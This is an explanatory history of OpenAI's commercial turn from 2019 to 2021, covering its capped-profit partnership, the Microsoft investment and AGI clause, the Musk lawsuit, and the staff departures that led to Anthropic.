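# OpenAI's Turn to Commerce, 2019–2021, and the Departures That Founded Anthropic

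## OpenAI before 2019, and what "losing out" would mean

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Between March 2019 and early 2021, its leaders set up a company that could take investors' money, accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, and started selling access to the language model GPT-3. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with a group of colleagues. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

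In a common account, the OpenAI staff who worried most about the dangers of AI lost a fight against commercial interests. Testing that account requires knowing what happened inside OpenAI, and much of that stayed private until a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission. The case made emails, private notes and depositions public but settled little about what they show. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the jury never reached the merits. Each side also chose which documents to publish, so the record is extensive but skewed.

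### A nonprofit that needed billions

In its founding notice, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Researchers would publish their work, and the laboratory would share any patents. Musk and Altman were co-chairs. Funders had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny part of it in the first few years.

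Most of that billion never arrived. In a March 2024 post about its history with Musk, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. The original plan was to raise $100 million, but Musk argued for announcing $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless," and offered to cover whatever others did not give. As late as July 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) described a laboratory that had a $1 billion endowment and still needed more money. OpenAI's much smaller receipts help explain that need.

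OpenAI spent heavily on salaries, but computing was the larger problem. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, earned more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to tax filings that Kahn cited. For computing, OpenAI at first relied on discounts and donations. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, found that Amazon had supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million, and that Altman negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft in 2016. In June 2017, Musk asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with the latest graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train neural networks) so that OpenAI could build a system to play the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive called the cost "a non-starter," and OpenAI went to Google.

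Sutskever explained the change in a June 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) published in a December 2024 post about Musk. Until recently, he wrote, a large cluster let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one, so an academic group could keep pace with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs in one experiment, which allowed experiments 100 times larger than a single machine could run in similar time. Sutskever credited 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. By his reasoning, the smallest cluster worth having was now 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He also guessed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

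OpenAI then made a version of the argument public in *AI and compute* (2018), which Dario Amodei co-wrote. It reported that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. Amodei, who later led the departures, had therefore helped make the case for the spending that made OpenAI seek investors. The split in 2020 was probably not over whether bigger models would matter.

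### The talks of 2017 and Musk's exit

Musk had doubted the nonprofit form from the beginning. In November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. By July 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, had come to a similar view. Brockman outlined a plan for Musk in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date.

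The talks broke down over control. Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI. He also wanted to be chief executive, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company." OpenAI later described this as a demand for absolute control, but the email was milder, because Musk added that his control would change quickly. He had in mind a board of about sixteen on which he would hold a quarter of the influence. Brockman and Sutskever doubted that this promise would hold once AGI was near. On 20 September 2017 they wrote to Musk that his structure left him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI."

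In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgments, that they did not understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons for wanting it had changed. Some of OpenAI's leaders therefore distrusted Altman before Microsoft invested or OpenAI had a product. Musk answered within minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

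Brockman's private notes from that November became the most contested pages in the lawsuit. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," and that if they then set up a "b-corp" (a for-profit with a public purpose) three months later, "it was a lie." The judge quoted the passage in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial, and Musk's lawyer took the ruling as confirmation that there was evidence of knowingly false assurances, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI printed more of the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and argued that Brockman was weighing Musk's conditions for further support, and turned them down because accepting them in bad faith would have been deceptive. The longer extracts make that reading plausible, but they also contain the line "we truly want the b-corp," written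 sixteen months before OpenAI had a for-profit arm. The interest in bringing in investors came from inside the laboratory, well before Microsoft had any say in the matter.

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google." He had proposed folding it into Tesla, and they had refused. On 20 February OpenAI (2018) announced that he was leaving the board but would continue to donate and advise. The only reason it gave was a possible conflict with Tesla's growing work on AI, and it did not mention the struggle over control. Altman testified in 2026 that the exit raised the morale of employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*), though he was by then a defendant and had a strong interest in saying so. OpenAI had lost its largest donor and still had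 no way to pay for the computing its leaders wanted.

### The Charter

When OpenAI announced Musk's departure, it promised to set out principles for its next phase. These became its 2018 Charter. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," and that it would try to build safe AGI itself but would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

The best-known commitment, the assist clause, comes from a worry that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If another "value-aligned" project that takes safety seriously gets near AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

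The clause is narrower than its reputation suggests. It applies only when another project is ahead and counts as value-aligned, and OpenAI did not specify who would make that judgment. Years later, *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one of the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported that the commitment is missing from the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026.

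The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be on "the cutting edge of AI capabilities," because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources," and to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. The Charter therefore offered little support to staff who objected to having investors or keeping research secret at all. They could appeal to its promises to minimize conflicts of interest and to avoid a race, but whether OpenAI had kept those promises would be a matter of degree.

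### The people and the dates

In March 2019 OpenAI had around 100 employees in three areas, which it described as capabilities (advancing what AI systems can do), safety (keeping those systems aligned with human values) and policy (ensuring they are appropriately governed) (OpenAI, 2019). An employee's area was a poor guide to what they worried about. Amodei, for example, led the teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, which was capabilities work, and he was also among the people most concerned about catastrophe. "Safety-minded staff" here means employees in any area who gave high priority to preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI.

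Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who all stayed, had been at OpenAI from the start. Altman, who had run the startup incubator Y Combinator, was chief executive by March 2019. Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chairman and chief technology officer, and Sutskever was chief scientist. Mira Murati, who also stayed, led the launch of OpenAI's first commercial product and by the end of 2020 was responsible for research, product and partnerships.

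Among those who left, Dario Amodei had trained in biophysics and worked on AI at Google before joining in mid-2016. His sister Daniela came from Stripe, recruited by her friend Brockman, and worked on engineering management and hiring before helping to lead the language project. Jack Clark, a former journalist, ran policy. Holden Karnofsky was in an odd position between the groups. He sat on the board, was married to Daniela Amodei, and had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took the risks of AI seriously early on. Much of this biography comes from a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima. The article draws on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders.

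The main public events fall within about two years. One of them, the second Microsoft deal, stayed secret until January 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, a company whose investors can earn only up to a fixed limit |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
| May 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3 |
| June 2020 | OpenAI launches the API, an interface through which customers' software can use its models |
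| September 2020 | Microsoft takes an exclusive licence to GPT-3 |
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces Dario Amodei's departure and Murati's new role |
| March 2021 | Microsoft agrees to invest up to $2 billion more |
| May 2021 | Anthropic announces itself to the public |

### The question, and four explanations

Commercialization here means both raising money from investors who expect a return and earning revenue from models. Safety-minded staff lost out to it only if a commercial decision denied them something specific they wanted, such as rejecting a deal, delaying a launch, or getting more people and computing for safety research. Their departures count as evidence only if that loss helped cause them, since people can lose an argument at work and stay, or leave for other reasons.

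Records made before December 2020 deserve more weight than anything said since, because both companies have a stake in how the departures are explained. Anthropic's leaders have built its brand on being the safer company, so they benefit if people believe the founders left on principle. OpenAI benefits if people believe the split was amicable or came from wounded egos.

If the people who left had lost a dispute over commercialization, there should be signs from 2019 and 2020 that they objected to particular steps, such as the Microsoft investment or the API, and that Altman or the board overruled them. Safety research might also have been losing staff or computing power to products before they left.

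Loss of trust in leaders is a different complaint, because someone can accept investors and products in principle and still refuse to pursue them under people who do not keep their word. People with this complaint would object to broken promises and conflicting assurances, in non-commercial matters as well as in deals. Colleagues with no special interest in safety would probably have similar grievances.

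Rivalry over power and credit would leave a record of quarrels about titles, reporting lines, publicity and who could work on which project, often unrelated to safety. Those who left might also have asked for a better position as a condition of staying.

The fourth explanation is that the leavers wanted to pursue a different plan, which does not require that they lost out at OpenAI. If this is right, they should have been able to say what kind of laboratory they wanted, and should then have built one that differed from OpenAI in those respects. OpenAI (2020) came closest to this account when it announced Amodei's exit, saying his new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research." The company was describing a future rival, relaying what the people leaving had said, in a notice written to sound friendly.

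All four can be true at once, and they reinforce one another. A researcher who distrusts an executive will want firmer safeguards in a contract with Microsoft than a colleague who trusts him. A quarrel over who runs the language project is partly about who decides when the model goes on sale. In Hagey and Jin's account, as To Vima carried it, both safety concerns and jockeying over power and credit led to the exits. How much each mattered is harder to establish, in particular whether the same people would have stayed at an equally commercial OpenAI under different leaders.

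## The capped-profit company of March 2019

OpenAI took its first commercial step on 11 March 2019, when it announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that took on most of its staff. Unlike a charity, the partnership could offer investors a share of future profits. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed limit. Anything above the limit would belong to the original charity, which OpenAI now called OpenAI Nonprofit.

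### Who controlled it and who could profit

A limited partnership has a general partner, which runs the business, and limited partners, who have a financial stake but no day-to-day control. OpenAI Nonprofit was the general partner of OpenAI LP. The limited partners were its employees and investors, who at first included Khosla Ventures and board member Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. An investor could therefore own a large share of the returns without any say in which models OpenAI built. The main exception was for Major Decisions, such as a merger, which needed limited partners' approval. Microsoft would soon hold enough of the partnership to block these decisions.

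OpenAI LP owed its primary duty to the Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake." The paperwork began with a notice in a big purple box. A similar notice opens the 2023 company agreement of Aestas, LLC, a related holding company. The notice told members that the company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could put all its cash into research without owing them anything.

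These terms gave the board a strong defence if it sacrificed revenue for safety, because investors had agreed in advance that it could. They did much less for an employee who thought the board was putting revenue ahead of safety. The Charter's promises are loosely worded, and enforcing a charity's purpose falls mainly to state attorneys general, not to its staff.

The charity could also rewrite its legal purpose. In its 2015 certificate of incorporation, it promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable." In April 2020 it changed "open source" to "distribute," according to OpenAI's (2025) motion for a ruling without a trial in the Musk case. Two months later OpenAI launched the API, which let customers use its models without receiving copies of them.

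OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, which meant at most three on a board of eight. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay investors or employees.

OpenAI did not explain in the announcement who would decide that a vote involved such a conflict, or whether an indirect stake counted. The question of indirect stakes applied to two board members from the first day. Hoffman's foundation was an investor, and Karnofsky was married to an employee, Daniela Amodei. The rules also covered only stakes in the partnership itself. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers pointed out that Altman owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which had since signed multibillion-dollar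 deals with OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

Employees gained what OpenAI called "startup-like equity." The Aestas, LLC agreement shows how such stakes could work by 2023. A quarter of a member's stake vested after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. A member who left had 60 days to sign a general release of legal claims against the company or lose the whole stake. These terms date from more than two years after Dario Amodei's exit, so the people who left in 2020 may have signed different ones.

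In 2019, OpenAI disclosed only the last step in the order in which the partnership would pay everyone, with whatever remained above the caps going to the nonprofit. The *Wall Street Journal* reported fuller terms in October 2024, and the columnist Matt Levine worked through them in Money Stuff's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024). Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion by then, so the order reported in 2024 reflects several later deals.

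| Slice of OpenAI's total profit | Microsoft | Employees and other investors | OpenAI Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $194 million | 0% | 100%, all to earlier investors | 0% |
| Next $17.3 billion | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Following slice, of undisclosed size | 49% | 49% (41% to employees, 8% to investors) | 2% |
| Everything above the caps | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Levine calculated that on these terms, lifetime profits of $10 billion would bring Microsoft $7.35 billion. The nonprofit, which controlled OpenAI but was paid last, would get nothing. Even if profits reached $100 billion, its 2% share would come to only about $1.65 billion, assuming that no one had yet reached a cap.

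### The cap in numbers

OpenAI capped the returns of its first round of investors at 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch explained on the day of the announcement that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. Any returns beyond that go to the nonprofit. The cap doesn't affect an investor who makes 40 times their money, which is already an excellent return.

First-round investors would reach the cap when OpenAI was worth 100 times its 2019 value, whatever the size of their stakes. OpenAI gave no valuation in its announcement. If we assume it was worth $3 billion, a $10 million investment would have bought one three-hundredth of the company, and that share would reach its $1 billion cap when OpenAI was worth $300 billion.

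Dilution raises the valuation at which a first-round investor reaches the cap, because issuing shares to new investors leaves existing holders with a smaller fraction of the company. If a first-round investor has kept a fraction *r* of the original holding, the company must be worth $300 billion divided by *r* before the stake reaches its cap. Microsoft's stake was about 27% in October 2025, and OpenAI said it would have been 32.5% without the most recent funding rounds, so those rounds alone left Microsoft with 83% of its earlier fraction.

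| Fraction of the original holding kept | Company value at which a 100-times cap is reached |
|---|---|
| 100% | $300 billion |
| 83% | about $360 billion |
| 60% | $500 billion |
| 35% | about $857 billion |
| 30% | $1 trillion |

OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it abolished the caps in October 2025, and around $852 billion by May 2026. On the $3 billion assumption, first-round investors who had lost less than 40% of their holding to dilution had already reached the cap on paper when it was abolished. A lower starting value would have brought them there sooner. The table treats partnership stakes as ordinary shares, which they were not, and it measures paper value, whereas the cap applied to money paid out. OpenAI was losing billions, so no investor was close to collecting a hundredfold return in cash. Investors still had reason to care about the cap before there were profits to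 share, because a ceiling on future payouts limits what a buyer will pay for a stake today.

Caps varied because OpenAI negotiated them with each limited partner in advance, and it expected to set lower ones in later rounds. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post compiling public information, reports that by 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now," apparently for new investors. An investor with a fivefold cap reaches it once the company's value has grown fivefold, ignoring dilution. Later investors therefore faced a much tighter limit than the well-known 100-fold cap.

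The cap was still generous to investors when applied to large sums. Sutskever had thought AGI hardware would cost at most $10 billion. If OpenAI had raised that much at a 100-times cap, it could have owed investors $1 trillion. OpenAI said success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. The cap was designed for the possibility that AGI would make OpenAI richer than any company had ever been. In any lesser success, most of the money would go to the limited partners.

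### OpenAI's reasons and its promise about products

OpenAI said it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, attracting and keeping talent, and building AI supercomputers. It knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much money while serving its mission.

Years later, the company gave the same explanation in court, telling the judge that by 2017 it clearly needed more money than donors could provide, and that it decided on a for-profit subsidiary in 2018. The emails of 2017 support this account, though a defendant's filing deserves some suspicion. The need for money explains why OpenAI wanted investors, but not why it had to cap their returns at 100 times their investment rather than 20. OpenAI's only stated reason for the figure was that it matched the risks.

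The announcement's statements about products held up worst, because OpenAI launched a commercial product fifteen months later. It had written that its day-to-day work was not changing and that it could create the most value by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products." It had hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI.

OpenAI introduced the passage with "Today, we believe" and only hoped to put off the question of revenue, so it was never a binding commitment. Still, staff learned from it what kind of company they were joining. Someone who accepted investors in 2019 because products were a distant prospect had a fair grievance in June 2020, though over a change of plan rather than a breach of contract.

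There is little sign that safety-minded staff opposed the partnership. Jack Clark, who later left for Anthropic, told TechCrunch that "this isn't much of a shift internally" and that OpenAI had been discussing it with everyone involved for more than a year. Clark was speaking for the company, so his answer is weak evidence of what he thought. The day after the announcement, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote in a blog post, *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, that current and former employees on Twitter described a lot of internal discussion and voiced cautious support. He noted that this was an obviously biased sample. Nothing public from the time shows that the people who left in 2020 had argued against the for-profit company and lost.

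### The argument over the cap

Outside OpenAI, the reaction was harsher. TechCrunch reported worries that the structure was limited "in name only," and argued that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment would have served many of the same purposes and still allowed huge returns. It compared OpenAI's forecast of enormous value to offering great terms on Martian real estate. It also contrasted OpenAI's founding promise with the new company, which would make decisions with financial returns in mind.

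Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had reacted similarly a year earlier to OpenAI's plans for a commercial arm. In a March 2018 email that GeekWire found among the court documents, he wondered whether the big donors knew about the plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back."

Irpan thought the two sides were arguing past each other. People who believed that AGI might come soon, and would need vast amounts of computing, found the new company reasonable because a laboratory without money would have no influence over what happened. The critics understood this argument but thought OpenAI did not believe it and was using it as cover for staying solvent. Irpan gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2045. He gave the new company lukewarm approval, reasoning that if AGI came soon,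 it would be good that OpenAI had the money, and if it did not, some investors would lose money and some interesting research would get done.

OpenAI instead reached a third outcome, in which commercial success came first. By late 2025 its revenue was running at more than $13 billion a year, although nobody had verified that it had built AGI. That success brought in investors who had a great deal to gain from changing the terms. Irpan had seen that risk, and his list of critics' questions included what would stop a 100-times cap from becoming a 1,000-times cap later. Nothing in the announcement would prevent such a change, since OpenAI reserved the right to update the structure "as the world changes."

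On 14 July 2019, the month Microsoft announced its investment, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote about the cap to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other executives. She wrote that it was "larger than 90% of public companies," apparently comparing the most Microsoft could earn with what most listed companies are worth. "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic," she wrote, adding that the decision was Altman's. Hers was the most telling criticism of the cap, because she was writing privately and a loose cap suited her employer.

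Even TechCrunch's stricter figure of 20 times would probably not have changed Hood's mind, since it allowed a return of up to $20 billion on a $1 billion investment. She also saw that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud computing, which the cap did not limit, than from any capped return.

### How the cap ended

OpenAI tightened the cap for new investors and later loosened it for everyone. In 2023 The Information and *The Economist* reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI had not acknowledged this change. If the increase compounds, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 250 times after five years and pass 1,000 times in the thirteenth. Such a cap would limit only investments that keep growing by more than 20% a year. At the 2026 trial Musk's lawyers said that Microsoft's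 stake grew by 20% annually, probably referring to the same term.

By October 2024 Levine thought Microsoft's newest $750 million was "probably more like common equity," and in May 2025 he wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (Levine, 2025) that every investor's cash flows had been capped "until recently." OpenAI had evidently begun to relax the cap for new investment before formally dropping it.

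OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would unwind the capped-profit structure. Its first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the board announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control but that the company would still remove the caps. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that capped profit "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. He told reporters that the company needed "a more understandable structure" and that better access to capital would make acquisitions easier, according to Fortune (2025).

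The journalist Garrison Lovely found this unconvincing in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. He argued that if competition meant OpenAI would never earn trillions, investors would have no reason to remove the caps. Their reported eagerness to do so suggested that they thought the caps might limit their returns. The arithmetic above supports him, at least for the earliest investors. Altman's point about simplicity has some merit too, because, as Money Stuff explained, anyone buying ordinary stock in OpenAI would first have had to work out the value of Microsoft's complicated claim. But SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, made half of a $40 billion investment conditional on the end of the cap as well as the restructuring, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, a summary of the deal by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

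OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The partnership's successor became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. All its owners now hold the same ordinary stock, with no limit on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years.

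Whether the charity gained or lost depends on OpenAI's lifetime profit, *P*. Under the old terms, the charity received almost nothing until investors and employees had collected their capped total, *K*, and everything after that. If *P* is larger than *K*, the old terms give the charity *P* − *K* and the new ones give it 0.26 × *P*. The two are equal when *P* is about 1.35 times *K*, and above that the old terms give the charity more.

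The size of *K* is unknown. In Levine's illustration, Microsoft could collect ten times its money and would reach its cap once total profits came to about $272 billion. If everyone else reached their caps at the same point, the charity would be better off under the new terms with lifetime profits below about $368 billion, and worse off above that. At $1 trillion, it would have received about $730 billion under the old terms, compared with $260 billion under the new ones, leaving aside the warrant and further dilution.

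The gap is widest in the case that OpenAI designed the cap for. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes a calculation by Lovely, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth, that puts OpenAI's value at $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion at that valuation. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury in 2026 that the nonprofit's holding, by then worth roughly $200 billion, made it one of the best-funded charities in the world. Each side was right about its own scenario, since OpenAI had traded a claim on extreme success for a much better position in ordinary success.

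The nonprofit's control of the company outlasted the cap on profits. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, although when the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The California Attorney General (2025) required that the Safety and Security Committee remain part of the nonprofit, with an effective right of approval. The new plans were less explicit that the mission would always come first. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who led a public campaign against the restructuring, complained in May 2025 that the 2019 announcement "made the primacy of the mission very clear" and that the new statements had not.

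### The lawsuit over the restructuring

Musk asked a federal court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. He argued that his donations had created such a trust, and that Altman and Brockman had breached it by moving the charity's staff and intellectual property into a company and enriching themselves. OpenAI replied that Musk had attached no specific conditions to his donations and that it had needed the new structure to compete with Google DeepMind.

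On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder (2026) reported that jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. Because the merits were not decided, the result does not endorse the restructuring, and Musk's complaint that he lost on "a calendar technicality" is a fair description of the jury's decision.

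Musk sued in 2024, and the time limit for suing was three years. He said he realized what was happening only in late 2022, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. OpenAI's evidence included a March 2019 exchange in which Altman sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit company and Musk asked OpenAI to "be explicit" that he had no financial interest in it. He therefore knew about the basic structure from the start, though not about the later deals that gave Microsoft such a large share of the company.

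The trial also added little on whether safety-minded staff lost out. Law360 reported that each side accused the other of neglecting AI safety, but the judge repeatedly stopped them from presenting evidence or arguing at length about it, and would not let lawyers respond to jurors' questions on the subject.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a ruling on an appeal.

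## Microsoft's $1 billion and what it bought

Four months after OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it. That was more than seven times the roughly $133.2 million that OpenAI (2025) counted in donations between 2016 and 2020. Microsoft received no board seat, and any formal power it gained came through contracts. The two companies kept many of the terms private until Musk's lawsuit exposed them.

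### What each side promised

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal in a joint press release on 22 July 2019 (Microsoft, 2019). They said they would build new supercomputing technology together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI would move its work there, and Microsoft would become its "preferred partner for commercializing new AI technologies." Brockman wrote in a post the same day that Microsoft would be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and that OpenAI intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (OpenAI, 2019).

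GeekWire reported that the agreement also included an option for a second $1 billion. In *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, a Verge article on the unsealed evidence, Heath quoted Musk's lawyers as claiming that Microsoft's board had approved $2 billion, but the company invested only half because a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize." The quoted words are a fragment chosen by a hostile party. Microsoft's executives also disagreed about the investment, which could alone explain why the company started with half.

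Still, Microsoft later used money as pressure. Murati wrote in her notes that the most-cited goal inside OpenAI in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see that figure to justify investing as much as $10 billion more.

According to the lawyers, Microsoft could earn up to 20 times its investment, or $20 billion, and OpenAI agreed to Microsoft's request to leave this cap out of its announcement. Staff and outsiders who read only the public statements therefore knew about the 100-times cap for the first investors but not the cap for Microsoft, the largest investor.

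OpenAI gave up its bargaining power over computing, its greatest need, when it agreed in July 2019 to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. Before then, it had left Amazon for Microsoft in 2016 after a dispute over terms, and had gone to Google in 2017 when Microsoft refused to supply servers for the Dota 2 project. Because OpenAI wanted the investment largely to pay for computing, Microsoft could expect to get much of its $1 billion back as Azure revenue.

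Microsoft was a "preferred" partner rather than an exclusive one, so OpenAI could still sell its own technology, though Brockman's post suggested otherwise. He wrote that the most obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus," and he presented licensing as the way to avoid that change. OpenAI launched a product, its API, eleven months later.

The scope of Microsoft's 2019 licence is less certain. GeekWire describes it in general terms as a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, while Musk's lawyers wrote that it covered a single model. The lawyers had no obvious reason to understate what Microsoft received, so their narrower description is probably right. Microsoft took its exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020.

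### Where Microsoft's rights stopped

The licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology, so Microsoft could make money from what OpenAI built on the way to AGI, but not from AGI itself. This limit let OpenAI tell its staff that it had sold something less important and kept the technology its mission was about. Microsoft risked losing access just as the technology became most valuable.

Under the terms in force before October 2025, OpenAI's board decided whether the company had reached AGI. If the board declared that it had, Microsoft would lose access to future models, GeekWire reported. The 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit at the 2026 trial, defines AGI in almost the same words as the Charter, as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

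That definition works better as a statement of purpose than as a contract term. It leaves open which jobs count, how to measure performance, and whether a system that could do the work but has not yet done it would qualify. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that a deal that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something more concrete.

In December 2024 The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors. In October 2025 the companies gave an independent panel the final say over any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft secured its rights through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision. A new agreement in April 2026 appears to have ended the AGI clause.

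The boundary had a more basic safety flaw, because it depended on how capable a system was, and a system can be dangerous long before it outperforms people at most jobs. A model that was poor at most office work but very good at helping amateurs make a pathogen would have been pre-AGI by the contract's definition. If Microsoft had licensed it, OpenAI's board could not have used the AGI clause to withhold it. The clause protected OpenAI's control over AGI but not over earlier systems, which include all of its products to date.

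### OpenAI's bill and Microsoft's change of mind

OpenAI's reasons for wanting the money are well documented. In August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever worried that the data centre they needed would alone cost more than $100 million, according to Zilis's notes in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI's total revenue that year, most of it donations, was about $33 million. In December 2018 Musk told Altman that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote. Musk was by then pursuing AI at Tesla, so his pessimism was partly self-serving, but Altman did not dispute the need. He replied that OpenAI had a good path to the capital and was moving too slowly.

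There is slight evidence that OpenAI could have raised more money as a nonprofit. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer substantially more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. This account is third-hand, and nothing in the exhibit suggests that Karnofsky had billions in mind. Still, it is one of the few pre-deal records of someone close to the safety-minded staff disliking the commercial route.

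Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, gave a fuller warning in a note in January 2018. He thought a for-profit OpenAI would probably attract a lot of investment, but that building a product would "steal focus" from research and that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions." Musk forwarded the note to Brockman and Sutskever. Karpathy preferred attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would have given it one demanding owner instead of many investors. OpenAI's leaders had therefore heard the case against outside investors a year and a half before they signed with Microsoft.

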